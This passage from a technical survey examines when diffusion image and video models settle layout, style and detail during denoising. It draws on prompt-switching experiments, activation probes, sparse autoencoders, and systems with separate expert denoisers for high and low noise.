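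In the full method, GPT-4o writes up to three prompts and chooses the steps at which to switch between them. For a boxer doing a split, it starts with a prompt for a gymnast, switches to one for a boxer after a few steps, and then uses the original prompt. Its instructions assign layout and main colors to steps 0 to 2 of 50, object shape and pose to steps 3 to 6, identity and material to steps 7 to 10, and fine features to step 11 onward. Huberman and colleagues supply these ranges as guidance for GPT-4o, so they are not independent measurements of when each property becomes fixed.

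The researchers tested the method on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, using three sets of prompts. *Whoops!* contains 500 prompts that defy common sense, *Whoops-Hard* is a difficult subset of 100 of them, and *ContraBench* contains 40 new contradictory prompts. GPT-4o scored how well each picture fitted its original prompt, on a scale from 20 to 100. In two of the tests, they shifted the switch steps at random.

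| Model and prompts | *Whoops!* | *Whoops-Hard* | *ContraBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, original prompt throughout | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, staged, shifted by up to 1 step | 84.2 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, staged, shifted by up to 2 steps | 81.5 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original prompt throughout | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
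| Stable Diffusion 3, staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

People agreed with the automatic judge that staging helped. In a study with 61 participants, they preferred the staged pictures to those from ordinary FLUX.1-dev in 81% of comparisons for fit to the prompt and in 63% for visual quality. On simple prompts without contradictions, staging made almost no difference, with scores of 93.1 and 93.5.

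Some of the large gain on *Whoops-Hard* may come from how its prompts were selected. If the researchers chose them partly because the ordinary models had failed on them, a second attempt by any method would tend to look better. This objection applies less to the gains on *ContraBench* and the full *Whoops!* set.

Huberman and colleagues argue that once layout and overall shape have formed, later steps cannot revise them. The night scene alone is weak evidence for this, because the word "howling" stays in the prompt until the end, and its association with the moon might push the model toward night at every step. A stronger test would let the night scene form and then switch to a prompt that specifies only midday.

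The successful daytime picture is better evidence. It shows a howling wolf in daylight after the switch, although including the word from the start produced a night scene. The wolf's association with night evidently has less effect once a daytime layout exists. Object identity can still change at that point, since the dog becomes a wolf and the bird becomes a bat.

Timing still matters after the first switch. In a picture of a snowman in a desert, a snowman added to the prompt at step 5 came out smaller than one added earlier, because it had to fit into a landscape that had already formed. Introducing the full prompt too early brings back the unwanted association, and introducing it too late changes only fine details. But a shift of up to one step had little effect on the scores, and a shift of up to two kept most of the gain on *Whoops-Hard*. When the method failed, Huberman and colleagues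 blamed an unsuitable proxy in 63.3% of cases and the choice of steps in only 3.3%.

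## Measurements of what internal activations contain at each step

Prompt switching shows when a new prompt can still change an image, but not how much information about the image the network's activations already contain by then. To measure that, researchers examine the activations directly, mostly with probes and sparse autoencoders.

### What a probe can prove

To train a probe, a researcher generates images, saves one layer's activations at one step, and labels the finished pictures. The probe learns to predict the labels from the activations. Each combination of layer and step needs its own probe. Chen and colleagues trained probes for all 16 self-attention layers at all 15 steps on 246 images and tested them on 371. Their probes were linear, meaning they only multiply the activations by learned weights and add the results, so they can do little computation of their own.

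A layer has up to 1,280 numbers at each image position, so a probe might find a useful pattern by chance. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights. At the last step, the best of these probes reached an overlap of 0.30 with the main object's outline, while the average for the trained network was 0.85. They also probed depth, the distance of each part of the scene from the viewer. In one picture of a hotel room, the probe recovered the room's layout at step 5, while a standard depth estimator applied to the unfinished picture failed until step 11.

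Even when a probe succeeds, the network might not use the information the probe finds, and testing whether it does requires changing the activations. In the edits by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the median overlap between the shifted outline and the finished object was 0.69. The unedited objects had an overlap of 0.46 with the same shifted outlines.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A probe finds only what the researcher has labels for. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without labels. It takes the activations x at one image position and computes

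z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. The list z might have 5,120 entries, only 10 or 20 of them nonzero, so the autoencoder describes each activation with a few features. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, and adding that column to the activations strengthens the feature.

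People can often recognize what a feature responds to, such as grass or a breed of dog, but they add the label afterwards and it may be wrong. As with a probe, researchers have to make an edit to show that a feature affects the image.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained autoencoders and classifiers at several timesteps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using real photographs with added noise and an empty prompt. Features corresponded best to pet breeds at t = 25 and to broader categories, such as ships and elephants, at t = 200. This fits the idea that coarse distinctions tolerate more noise. However, the experiment measured how well the network recognizes existing photographs, not when it decides what to generate. It also tested no timesteps above 500, which leaves out the noisier half of the schedule.

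### Predicting layout at the first step

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study the generation process. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps on 200,000 prompts and saved activations at the first, middle and last steps from three cross-attention blocks: the U-Net's bottleneck, where the image grid is smallest, and the nearest blocks before and after it. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of block and timestep, with and without the prompt.

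To name the features, they generated images from another 40,000 prompts and used vision models to identify and outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active matched the object's outline closely enough. The researchers could then predict where the men in a new picture would appear:

1. At each image position, find the most active features and look up the objects associated with them.
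2. Convert those names into a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings.
3. Mark the positions where this vector is close enough to the vector for "men".

On 5,000 new prompts, predictions from the bottleneck features at the first step had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished images, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Two regions of equal size with an overlap of 0.26 share about 41% of their area. The bottleneck has 8 by 8 positions, each covering 64 by 64 pixels, and the block after it gave more accurate outlines.

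Accuracy had largely levelled off by the middle step, though the features kept becoming more specific. In one picture of a church, the predicted area at the last step left out the doors and windows, presumably because they had their own features.

The clean-image estimate at the first step shows no sign of the scene, so even a rough prediction is notable. But some of the accuracy could come from objects' typical positions, since sky, for example, is usually at the top of a picture. Tinaz and colleagues also found some features that are active only at particular edges or corners, regardless of content. Comparing the result with a guess based on each object's usual position would show how much about an individual image can be predicted from the features.

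### Editing layout and style at different stages

Tinaz and colleagues then edited the bottleneck features during three stages of generation: the first 40% of the steps, the next 40% and the last 20%. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. They tested ten objects in all four quarters. To change style, they strengthened a feature across the whole image, using features associated with cartoons, paintings, and sea and sand. They counted a style edit as successful if it increased the CLIP similarity between the image and the feature's associated words.

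| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average change in CLIP similarity | Difference from the original (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

Random placement would put an object in the chosen quarter 25% of the time. Early edits could therefore move objects reliably, but late edits could not. In one middle-stage example, strengthening the "book" feature turned a teacup into a book but left the large book where it was.

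Early style edits changed the composition without producing the intended style. Middle-stage edits gave pictures a cartoon look or a sandy texture while leaving objects in place, and late edits changed only minor textures. The 78% success rate for late edits looks high because even a tiny increase in similarity counted as success.

Neither comparison between stages is entirely fair. When moving objects, the researchers set the edit strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, so the middle-stage edits might have failed partly because they were weaker. But those edits did distort the pictures, which suggests they were strong enough to have some effect. The style comparison favors the middle stage because the researchers chose the style features there, partly by looking at pictures that activated them. For the other stages, they picked the features whose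 associated words were most similar to those of the middle-stage features. Those words name objects, so an early feature with similar words may not represent a cartoon style.

Edits at the bottleneck can also fail because the same information takes another route. A U-Net's skip connections carry activations directly from its first half to its second. Classifier-free guidance also runs the network without the prompt, and Tinaz and colleagues did not edit that run. They suggest that these routes explain why early edits had to be so strong. The routes might also make later edits fail, so the 35% and 23% do not prove that an object's position can no longer change.

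In prompt-switching experiments, style was among the first properties to become fixed. If the middle-stage result is right, editing activations may still change some aspects of style after changing the prompt no longer can.

### Finding when a change entered the activations

A feature that is active at step 30 may have appeared at that step or much earlier. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, designed an autoencoder to separate the two cases. They sampled the bottleneck activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six timesteps and predicted each set from the previous one with a linear formula, which explained about two thirds of the variation. They then trained one autoencoder on the first set and on the part of each later set that the formula did not predict, so that the autoencoder's features would mostly represent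 new information.

One test switched the prompt, for example from cat to tiger, at one of four known steps. The step inferred from only the five features that changed most was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% by chance. With an autoencoder trained on the ordinary activations, the same method placed at least 98% of the switches in the first interval, regardless of when they occurred. A feature that spans the whole process can therefore make a late change look early.

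Tinaz and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate autoencoder for each timestep, but the features are then hard to match from one step to the next. Yeung and colleagues caution that their method shows when and where a feature changes but not what it means or whether it affects the picture.

### Predicting the quality of the finished image

If the activations contain the layout early, they may also indicate whether the final image will be good. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, published in March 2026, tests this on four generators with a method called Probe-Select. It uses 500,000 images per generator, five for each of 100,000 captions. The probe is a small neural network that takes activations from a single block as input. This is the third block of the expanding half in Stable Diffusion 2, block 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and block 28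 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

The probe learns to rank unfinished images as an automatic scoring model would rank the finished ones. The table shows rank correlations for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. ImageReward predicts human preferences, and the aesthetic score rates visual appeal.

| Generation complete | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
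|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Waiting until generation was 60% complete improved these correlations by at most 0.01. The paper suggests that ImageReward is easier to predict because it depends more on composition, while CLIP score depends more on fine texture. It also notes that CLIP scores are closer together and therefore harder to rank.

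Applying an ordinary scoring model to the clean-image estimate worked much less well. At 20%, its scores correlated with those of the finished images at only about 0.52, while the probe trained to predict the same scores reached 0.98. The activations may contain more information than the estimate, but scoring models are also not designed for blurry images.

The high correlations do not come entirely from the activations. For scores that depend on the prompt, the probe also receives the prompt. Because some prompts are harder than others, it could rank images from different prompts fairly well without learning much about the individual images.

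Choosing among images made from the same prompt is a better test. The researchers started five images per prompt, ran each for 20% of the steps, and finished only the most promising one. This takes 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 36% of the computation needed to finish all five. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.49 to 1.59 for Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.92 to 1.79 for FLUX.1-dev.

A second test on FLUX.1-dev gave smaller gains. Selecting the image with the best prediction gave a score of about 1.36 from ten images and about 1.45 from 100. The average without selection was about 0.95, similar to the first test. Choosing from ten or 100 images should have given a higher score than choosing from five did in the first test. Early activations evidently help identify good images in both tests, but this inconsistency makes it hard to know how accurate the predictions are.

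### The bend in prompt similarity

*CAST*, published in September 2026, tracks the clean-image estimate instead of the activations. The bend in CLIP similarity between the estimate and the prompt came between 11% and 21% of the way through denoising in the three models mentioned earlier. To locate it, *CAST* fits a smooth curve s to the average similarity and finds the point of greatest curvature, where curvature is

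|s″| / (1 + s′²)^(3/2)

Here s′ is the slope of the curve and s″ is the rate at which the slope changes. One weakness of this definition is that the location of the bend depends on the units. In an invented example, similarity rises by 0.2 in total and closes 63% of the remaining gap with every 5% of generation, which puts the bend at about 9%. Multiplying the same similarities by 100, as is often done with CLIP scores, moves the bend to about 32%. The measured percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than as exact times when layout forms, and even the comparison depends on how each sampler spaces its noise levels.

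*CAST* used the bend to choose which steps to train. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several images per prompt and learns from those that score well. To make the images differ, the sampler added random noise at two consecutive steps, chosen from the first 11 of 50 for FLUX.2-dev and from steps 2 to 7 for Qwen-Image-2512.

Training raised FLUX.2-dev's score from 83.2 to 86.0 and Qwen-Image-2512's from 78.0 to 80.8 on GenEval 2, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, numbers and arrangements. Every reinforcement learning run on a given model, including those with the simpler methods used for comparison, used the same range of steps, so these gains do not show that choosing that range helped. A fair test would repeat the training with later steps, or with steps from the whole process.

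A smaller analysis in *CAST* suggests that FLUX.2-dev handles different parts of a prompt at different steps. It compared the model's activations for images that did and did not satisfy a requirement, at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21 of generation. The activations differed most at step 3 for spatial relations and at step 7 for the number of objects. For attributes such as color or material, the differences were widespread from step 7 onward. The analysis covered only ten difficult prompts, with 64 images each.

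### Layout can be predictable and still change

At the first step, the network's input is pure noise, so anything a probe can read about the particular image must come from that noise, the prompt, and what the network has learned about typical pictures. Olearo and colleagues note that the starting noise strongly influences colors and poses regardless of the prompt.

In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an object's position in an image could be predicted from the starting noise alone. They generated images from 20,000 noise samples, using 25 prompts about five kinds of object, and recorded where the objects appeared. They then trained an object detector to predict the positions of sports balls from the noise.

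The detector scored 0.325 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then shuffled the positions among the noise samples and trained a detector on the shuffled data, which scored 0.201. That control still captures general tendencies, such as placing objects near the center, so the gap between the scores shows that the noise contains some information about where objects go in a particular image. A detector that also had to name the object scored only 0.091, which suggests that the noise affects where an object goes more than what it is.

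Ban and colleagues also tested noise that conflicted with the prompt. They asked for an object "on the right side" and chose noise that tended to place objects on the right or on the left. The object appeared on the right in 63.5% of images when the noise favored the right. When the noise favored the left, it appeared on the right in 35.0%, on the left in 32.5% and on both sides in 8.8%, and the rest were hard to judge. The noise therefore partly predicts the object's position before the first step, but the prompt can override it.

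The early edits by Tinaz and colleagues also show that a layout can change after its features become readable. Neither experiment measures how long this remains possible, because the prompt in one and the edits in the other acted from the first step. Prompt switching provides some evidence that it lasts longer, since replacing a bird with a kitten after about six of 50 steps in the earlier example still added a second kitten in a new place. To measure this directly, researchers could train a probe to predict an object's position at each step, then switch to a prompt asking for a different position at the same steps in the same images.

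## Systems with separate denoisers for high and low noise

If a denoiser does different work at high and low noise, a network that handles only one of these ranges might perform better there. Several groups have built image and video generators on this idea. Their systems contain between two and ten networks, called expert denoisers, which run one after another as the noise falls.

### More parameters at the same cost per step

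Larger networks tend to make better images, but each added layer slows every one of the dozens of denoising steps needed to generate an image. Adding experts avoids this slowdown because only one runs at each step. For example, if a generator has four denoisers with a billion parameters each, and each covers a quarter of the noise levels, it has four billion parameters in total but uses only one billion at any step. When Balaji and colleagues timed eDiff-I's base network on an NVIDIA A100 chip, adding layers made each pass slower, while adding experts left the time unchanged. The extra networks do require more memory and training.

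Balaji and colleagues took eDiff-I's declining attention to the prompt as a sign that early and late steps are different tasks. They argue that a shared network of limited size may not learn such varied behavior well, even though an ordinary denoiser receives t as an input and can therefore behave differently at different noise levels. With unlimited capacity and training, splitting the denoiser into separate networks would bring no benefit.

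### How eDiff-I divides the noise

Balaji and colleagues trained one shared network for 500,000 iterations and then made two copies, because training several networks from scratch would multiply the compute required. One copy continued training on the noisier half of the training examples and the other on the cleaner half. Each half can be split again in the same way, giving a binary tree with 2^l noise intervals after l rounds.

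"Half" here means half of the training examples, not half of the range of the noise level σ. During training, ln σ follows a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2. The first cut therefore falls at the median, σ = e^(−1.2), or about 0.30.

Nine full rounds of splitting would produce 512 networks. Experts for many of the intermediate intervals added little, so Balaji and colleagues extended the tree mainly at its two ends. The finished base model has three experts.

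| Expert | Share of training examples | Noise range |
|---|---|---|
| High noise | Top 1/512 | σ above 9.6 |
| Middle | The remaining 87% | σ from 0.076 to 9.6 |
| Low noise | Bottom 1/8 | σ below 0.076 |

The cuts follow from the normal distribution. One example in 512 lies more than 2.886 standard deviations above the mean, and one in eight lies more than 1.150 below it:

exp(−1.2 + 1.2 × 2.886) ≈ 9.6

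exp(−1.2 − 1.2 × 1.150) ≈ 0.076

The lower cut is less certain than the upper one. In the published training schedule, the middle expert skips only the bottom 1/16 of examples, which would put its lower limit at σ = 0.048.

At σ = 9.6, the noise is about 19 times as strong as the variation in the image. eDiff-I's base model works on pictures only 64 pixels wide, and by the frequency calculation in the theory section, noise this strong hides everything in them except waves with about one cycle across the width. The high-noise expert therefore stops when little more than a broad gradient of light and dark has emerged, and the middle expert produces most of the layout. Two further diffusion models, rather than the low-noise expert, add the finest detail of the finished picture as they enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels.

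The range above σ = 9.6 holds only 0.2% of the examples in shared training, but about a third of the sampling steps would fall there if eDiff-I spaced them like the EDM2 sampler discussed earlier. With 2,048 examples per iteration, 1.9 million iterations of shared training include only about 8 million examples from that range. The high-noise expert trained on about 100 million in its last 50,000 iterations alone. Part of its advantage may simply come from this additional training at high noise levels.

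### What eDiff-I's experts improved

One comparison rules out that explanation. Balaji and colleagues split a shared network after 500,000 iterations, trained two experts for 50,000 iterations each, split those, and trained the resulting four for another 50,000 each. Counting what it inherited, each final expert has had 600,000 iterations of training. The whole family has used

500,000 + 2 × 50,000 + 4 × 50,000 = 800,000

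so the researchers compared it with a single network trained for 800,000 iterations. (A figure caption describes this as an ensemble of two experts, but the sum only works for four.)

The experts and the shared network also get the same amount of training at each noise level. An expert that covers a quarter of the examples trains on each noise level in its range four times as often as a shared network would, so its last 50,000 iterations are equivalent to 200,000 iterations of shared training.

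The test used 5,000 captions from COCO, 5,000 much longer captions from Visual Genome, and guidance strengths from 0 to 10. On both sets, the experts had a better combination of FID and CLIP score across the whole guidance range. Neither more training overall nor more training at neglected noise levels can explain this, but the experts had four times as many denoiser parameters.

Balaji and colleagues also added experts to the full system one stage at a time and measured FID on 30,000 COCO captions, using images 256 pixels wide. Parameter counts include the text encoders.

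| Networks in the base model | Networks in the first enlarging model | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 6.8 billion | 7.35 |
| One | Two | 7.1 billion | 7.26 |
| Two (top 1/512 and the rest) | Two | 8.1 billion | 7.11 |
| Three | Two | 9.1 billion | 6.95 |

Each addition helped a little. The size of the last gain is unclear because the paper's text gives 7.04 for the final system instead of 6.95. That 0.09 difference is as large as the gain from splitting the enlarging model. The amount of training also differs here, since each of the two enlarging experts trained for 300,000 iterations on top of the shared network's 2 million.

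In a pair of example pictures, the version without experts left out the mountain described in the prompt and misspelled the lettering on two teddy bears' shirts. The version in the third row got both right. The two versions differ in both the base model and the enlarging model, so the examples don't isolate any one expert's contribution and can't show that the high-noise expert was responsible for the mountain.

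### Ten experts in ERNIE-ViLG 2.0

*ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a Chinese-language image generator from Baidu, takes a simpler approach. It divides the 1,000 timesteps into ten blocks of 100 and gives each block its own U-Net. Each U-Net has 2.2 billion parameters, and all ten share one text encoder, which brings the total to about 24 billion.

The researchers first trained a single U-Net for 350,000 steps, then copied it into ten experts and trained for another 90,000 steps in total. At each of these later steps, they drew a random timestep t and updated only expert number ⌊t/100⌋, so a timestep of 637 went to expert 6. Because they drew timesteps uniformly, each expert got about a tenth of the later training.

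FID on COCO fell from 8.07 with one U-Net to 7.23 with ten. But the single U-Net's score was measured at the end of the first training stage, so the ten experts had more training as well as more parameters. The often quoted 6.75 comes from generating four images per caption and using CLIP to pick the best.

Feng and colleagues tested the number of experts separately, using smaller U-Nets of 870 million parameters. They trained a shared network on 500 million samples and then trained each expert on 200 million more. Results improved steadily as the number of experts rose to ten. The numerals on a clock became clearer, a wolf and its suit were better proportioned, and, above all, textures looked more natural. We would expect both proportions and textures to improve if experts help throughout the denoising process, but these results don't show which expert caused which change.

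Each expert in this test trained on 200 million additional samples, so larger ensembles received more training overall, with 2 billion samples for ten experts. The researchers therefore also trained a single network on as many additional samples as two, five or ten experts saw in total. With 400 million, it did about as well as two experts, but it fell behind the ensembles as training continued.

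Feng and colleagues take the later gap as evidence for separating the stages, but a single network running out of capacity would also produce this gap. At equal training, two experts at first gained nothing from their specialization or their doubled size, and the advantage appeared only when there was much more data to learn from.

They also published attention maps from different experts. Attention to the prompt was spread almost evenly over the picture near t = 1000 and concentrated on the foreground objects near t = 0. Each map came from a different network, so the differences between maps reflect the weights as well as the noise.

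### Specialization or size

These comparisons do support the limited conclusion that, for networks of a given size, the best weights for one noise range are not the best for all of them. Otherwise, the experts in the matched eDiff-I test would have had no advantage over a network with the same training.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from dividing the work by noise level rather than from having more parameters. One useful control would be a single network with as many parameters as all the experts together. It would need more computation per step, but it would show whether a shared network can use the same capacity equally well. Another control would keep the number of experts but divide the work by something other than noise, such as the subject of the prompt. If an expert on animals and an expert on buildings improved the images just as much, dividing by noise level would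 have no special advantage. Neither Balaji and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues made these comparisons.

Even if separate denoisers for high and low noise clearly outperformed a single one, this would not show that concepts are also divided by noise level. Sclocchi and colleagues used object-free random fields as a control. The ideal denoiser for these fields blurs heavily at high noise and leaves the picture almost unchanged at low noise. Small networks might well do better with separate weights for these two tasks, even though the data contain no layout, objects or style to divide between them.

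A division that a network learns on its own would avoid some of these problems, because the researchers would not have chosen its boundaries.

### Two experts in Wan2.2

Some video generators also use separate experts for different noise levels. Wan-AI's *Wan2.2*, the model card for an open-weight video generator released in July 2025, describes two transformers with about 14 billion parameters each. The first handles high noise and, according to the card, focuses on overall layout. The second handles low noise and refines details. Only one transformer runs at each step, so 14 billion of the 27 billion total parameters are active at a time.

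The card defines the switch between them as the timestep at which SNR equals half its minimum value. This cannot be literally true, because SNR is at its minimum when generation starts and only rises from there. It could equal half that minimum only if the minimum is zero, and then the switch would come before the first step.

The settings used to run the released model give a definite value. NVIDIA's *Wan 2.2 T2V-A14B*, a guide for the company's training toolkit, puts the switch at 0.875 of the training timesteps, and vLLM's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B Diffusers*, a guide to running the model, lists the same number. Wan2.2 uses the straight-line mix of image and noise, so the SNR at that point is

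(0.125 / 0.875)² = 1/49 ≈ 0.02

The version that animates a starting picture switches slightly earlier, at t = 0.9, according to *Phased DMD* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The SNR there is 1/81, or about 0.012.

The high-noise expert covers only an eighth of the timesteps but a much larger share of the sampling steps. Wan2.2's sampler starts with evenly spaced values u between 1 and 0 and converts them to timesteps by

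t = s·u / (1 + (s − 1)·u)

where a larger shift s puts more steps at high noise. vLLM lists s = 5 for video 720 pixels high and s = 12 for 480 pixels. Solving for t = 0.875 gives u = 0.58 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. The high-noise expert therefore takes about 42% of the steps at the higher resolution and 63% at the lower one, with the switch at the same noise level both times.

This switch comes at an SNR close to that of the switch between eDiff-I's high-noise and middle experts, which is 1/9.6², or about 0.011. But by the log-odds calculation, choices that affect more values settle at a lower SNR. A video of 81 frames has far more values than a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, so much more of its layout can be settled by the time the SNR reaches 0.02. The high-noise experts in the two systems therefore do different jobs.

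### Replacing one expert with the older model

Wan-AI tested the design by combining the new experts with Wan2.1, the previous, single-denoiser version, and comparing the loss on held-out data.

| Setting | Network at high noise | Network at low noise |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wan2.1 | Wan2.1 |
| New high-noise expert only | Wan2.2 | Wan2.1 |
| New low-noise expert only | Wan2.1 | Wan2.2 |
| Full system | Wan2.2 | Wan2.2 |

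The full system had the lowest loss of the four compared. Each validation example has one noise level and goes to one network, so the total loss is a weighted sum of the losses at high and low noise. The result means that each new expert beats Wan2.1 in its own noise range. It can't show that the two experts work well together, because no example passes through both.

The comparison with Wan2.1 also doesn't show that specialization made Wan2.2's two denoisers better. Wan2.2 was trained on 65.6% more images and 83.2% more videos, and a single network trained on the same data might also have beaten Wan2.1 at both high and low noise.

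Researchers could learn more from the same four combinations by generating videos from the same starting noise and scoring layout, motion, identity and texture separately. If replacing the low-noise network changed the texture but not the layout, that would be direct evidence about what happens on each side of the switch. Training a separate pair of experts for this test would be better still, since it would remove the difference in data. NVIDIA's toolkit already trains the two experts one at a time, each on its own noise range, so researchers could teach a new style to just one of them and see which parts of the style appear.

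### What the high-noise expert produces alone

The closest thing to such a test comes from distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slower generator. Fan and colleagues distilled Wan2.2 from 40 steps to four, two for each expert. They first trained the high-noise expert only to turn pure noise into a partly denoised video, then froze it and trained the low-noise expert to remove the remaining noise.

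Fan and colleagues compared videos made by the high-noise expert alone, after the first two of four steps, with videos from all four steps. The first set already had the overall structure and motion, and the last two steps refined local details. They conclude that the high-noise expert is responsible for structure and motion.

The videos show that structure and motion are visible by the time the model switches experts. But a single shared network stopped at the same noise level might produce similar videos, so they are better evidence of the order in which a video forms than of any division of knowledge between the experts. The high-noise expert may have learned a great deal about texture that can't appear in two steps. The videos also don't show whether the structure can still change after the switch.

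Fan and colleagues came closer to isolating one expert by keeping the high-noise expert fixed and training the low-noise expert for either 100 or 400 iterations. With the same prompts and starting noise, the longer training changed lighting and fine texture but not composition. Lighting is usually a property of the whole picture, so the low-noise range evidently affects more than small details. However, both versions of the low-noise expert come from the same training run and have the same teacher, so they were unlikely to differ in composition. A low-noise expert with different training might change it more.

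Motion gives some further evidence about the high-noise range. An older distillation method, DMD2, sometimes requires the student to produce a finished video in a single step during training. Fan and colleagues applied DMD2 and their own method to Wan2.2 and measured movement between frames in videos from 220 prompts. The original model scored 10.26, their student 9.30 and the DMD2 student 3.23. Both students have two experts, so the number of parameters does not explain the difference. The DMD2 student's high-noise expert probably loses its ability to set up large movements because it also has to finish the video by itself. Attributing the difference to that expert is still a guess, because the two methods also train the low-noise expert differently.

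Their results also illustrate the problem of capacity. When they used four experts instead of two, with one step each, the motion score improved slightly, to 9.43, and FVD, a version of FID for video, improved from 700.9 to 578.2. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a training shortcut that four experts make unnecessary and partly to the additional trainable parameters.

Fan and colleagues also split models that began as a single network. For Qwen-Image, an image generator with 20 billion parameters, they trained one set of additional weights for the first two steps and another for the last two. Images from the same prompt varied slightly more than with DMD2 on LPIPS (0.322 against 0.309), but less on a second measure. On Wan2.1, the phased student's images were more varied on both measures. But the phased student again had the advantage of more parameters, so Fan and colleagues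 repeated the comparison on Wan2.2, where both students have two experts. The phased student's images were more varied there too. This supports their training method but doesn't show how much the second expert contributed, because neither student had a single shared denoiser.

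## Specialization by noise level that nobody imposed

If denoising has stages, a network that learns how to divide its computation should divide it by noise level. Some recent transformers can learn this division, unlike eDiff-I, ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 and Wan2.2, where the designers fixed it.

### How a router divides the work

In a transformer block, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately after attention. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many such networks, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. These networks are also called experts, but each is a small part of one layer, not a complete denoiser.

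Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DyLoMo-DiT*, trained such a model on ImageNet. For a token with features u, the router gives expert e the score

s_e = sigmoid(r_e · u)

where r_e is a learned vector and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The router adds a bias to each score and picks the experts with the highest totals. The layer returns a weighted sum of their outputs, plus the output of a shared expert that processes every token. During training, an automatic rule adjusts the biases to keep the experts about equally busy overall. An expert can still work mainly at high noise or mainly at low noise.

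The version that Li and colleagues analyzed has 16 layers, 14 of which have experts. Each of these 14 splits a token's features into four parts, and each part has its own router, which picks 6 of 16 experts, so the model has 896 experts in all. The model also runs its middle seven layers three times when t is below 500 and once otherwise. This rule imposes a boundary at t = 500 on the amount of computation but not on the choice of experts.

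### An abrupt switch near t = 555

Li and colleagues noised 2,048 images to ten timesteps and recorded which experts the routers chose. They compared the choices at neighboring timesteps using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The divergence was about 0.005 between most neighbors but 0.30 between t = 550 and t = 650. Using smaller steps, they traced the change to the interval from 550 to 560, where the divergence was 0.287. At the imposed boundary, between t = 499 and t = 500, it was only 0.002. The routing switched at the same place in every layer with experts.

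About 47% of the experts received more than 80% of their calls from one side of the switch, 300 of them from the low-noise side and 121 from the high-noise side. A control model that ran its middle layers twice at every timestep, and so had no imposed boundary, still switched between t = 560 and t = 570, and 36% of its experts passed the same 80% threshold. A model that never repeated its layers switched between t = 563 and t = 564. The schedule of passes therefore didn't create the division, though it may have strengthened it.

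### What the router knows about the timestep

These routers have no separate timestep input, but they don't have to infer the noise level from the image. Like other diffusion transformers, the model rescales and shifts each token's features by amounts that depend on t and the class label. If h is the original list of features, the router receives

u = g(t) h + b(t)

The router's score for expert e contains the term r_e · b(t), which is the same for every token in the image, so the router can favor an expert at certain timesteps without using the image.

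Li and colleagues tested this by noising images to one timestep and giving the network a different one. When the two were on opposite sides of the switch, the choice of experts was closer to the usual choice for the stated timestep in 95.5% of comparisons. The stated timestep explained 97% of the variation in a score for high-noise versus low-noise routing, and the actual noise explained 1%. (The test covered the three expert layers before the repeated ones.)

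The switch is so abrupt that it probably comes from the network and not from the images. The SNR changes by only about 1% between t = 563 and t = 564, while even the choice in the earlier two-image example is spread over a ninefold change in SNR. The network converts t into a learned list of numbers, the timestep embedding, and in all six models that Li and colleagues checked, this embedding jumped where the routing switched. Ordinary diffusion transformers trained in the same setting had no such jump there. Li and colleagues do not claim that the jump causes the switch.

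Part of the division could be a side effect of this timestep signal. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report on another image generator, reports that the rescaled features can differ in size by a factor of ten between high and low noise. The signal can then overwhelm the image content and send every token at a given timestep to the same experts. To avoid this failure, the model's router receives the features before rescaling, along with a separate timestep input.

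The routers in *DyLoMo-DiT* did not fail this completely. At low noise, tokens at the same position in two different images shared an average of 2.57 of their six experts, close to the 2.25 expected by chance, so the choice of experts must depend on content. The effective number of experts in use, out of 16, fell from 15.0 at low noise (t = 50) to 9.2 at high noise (t = 950).

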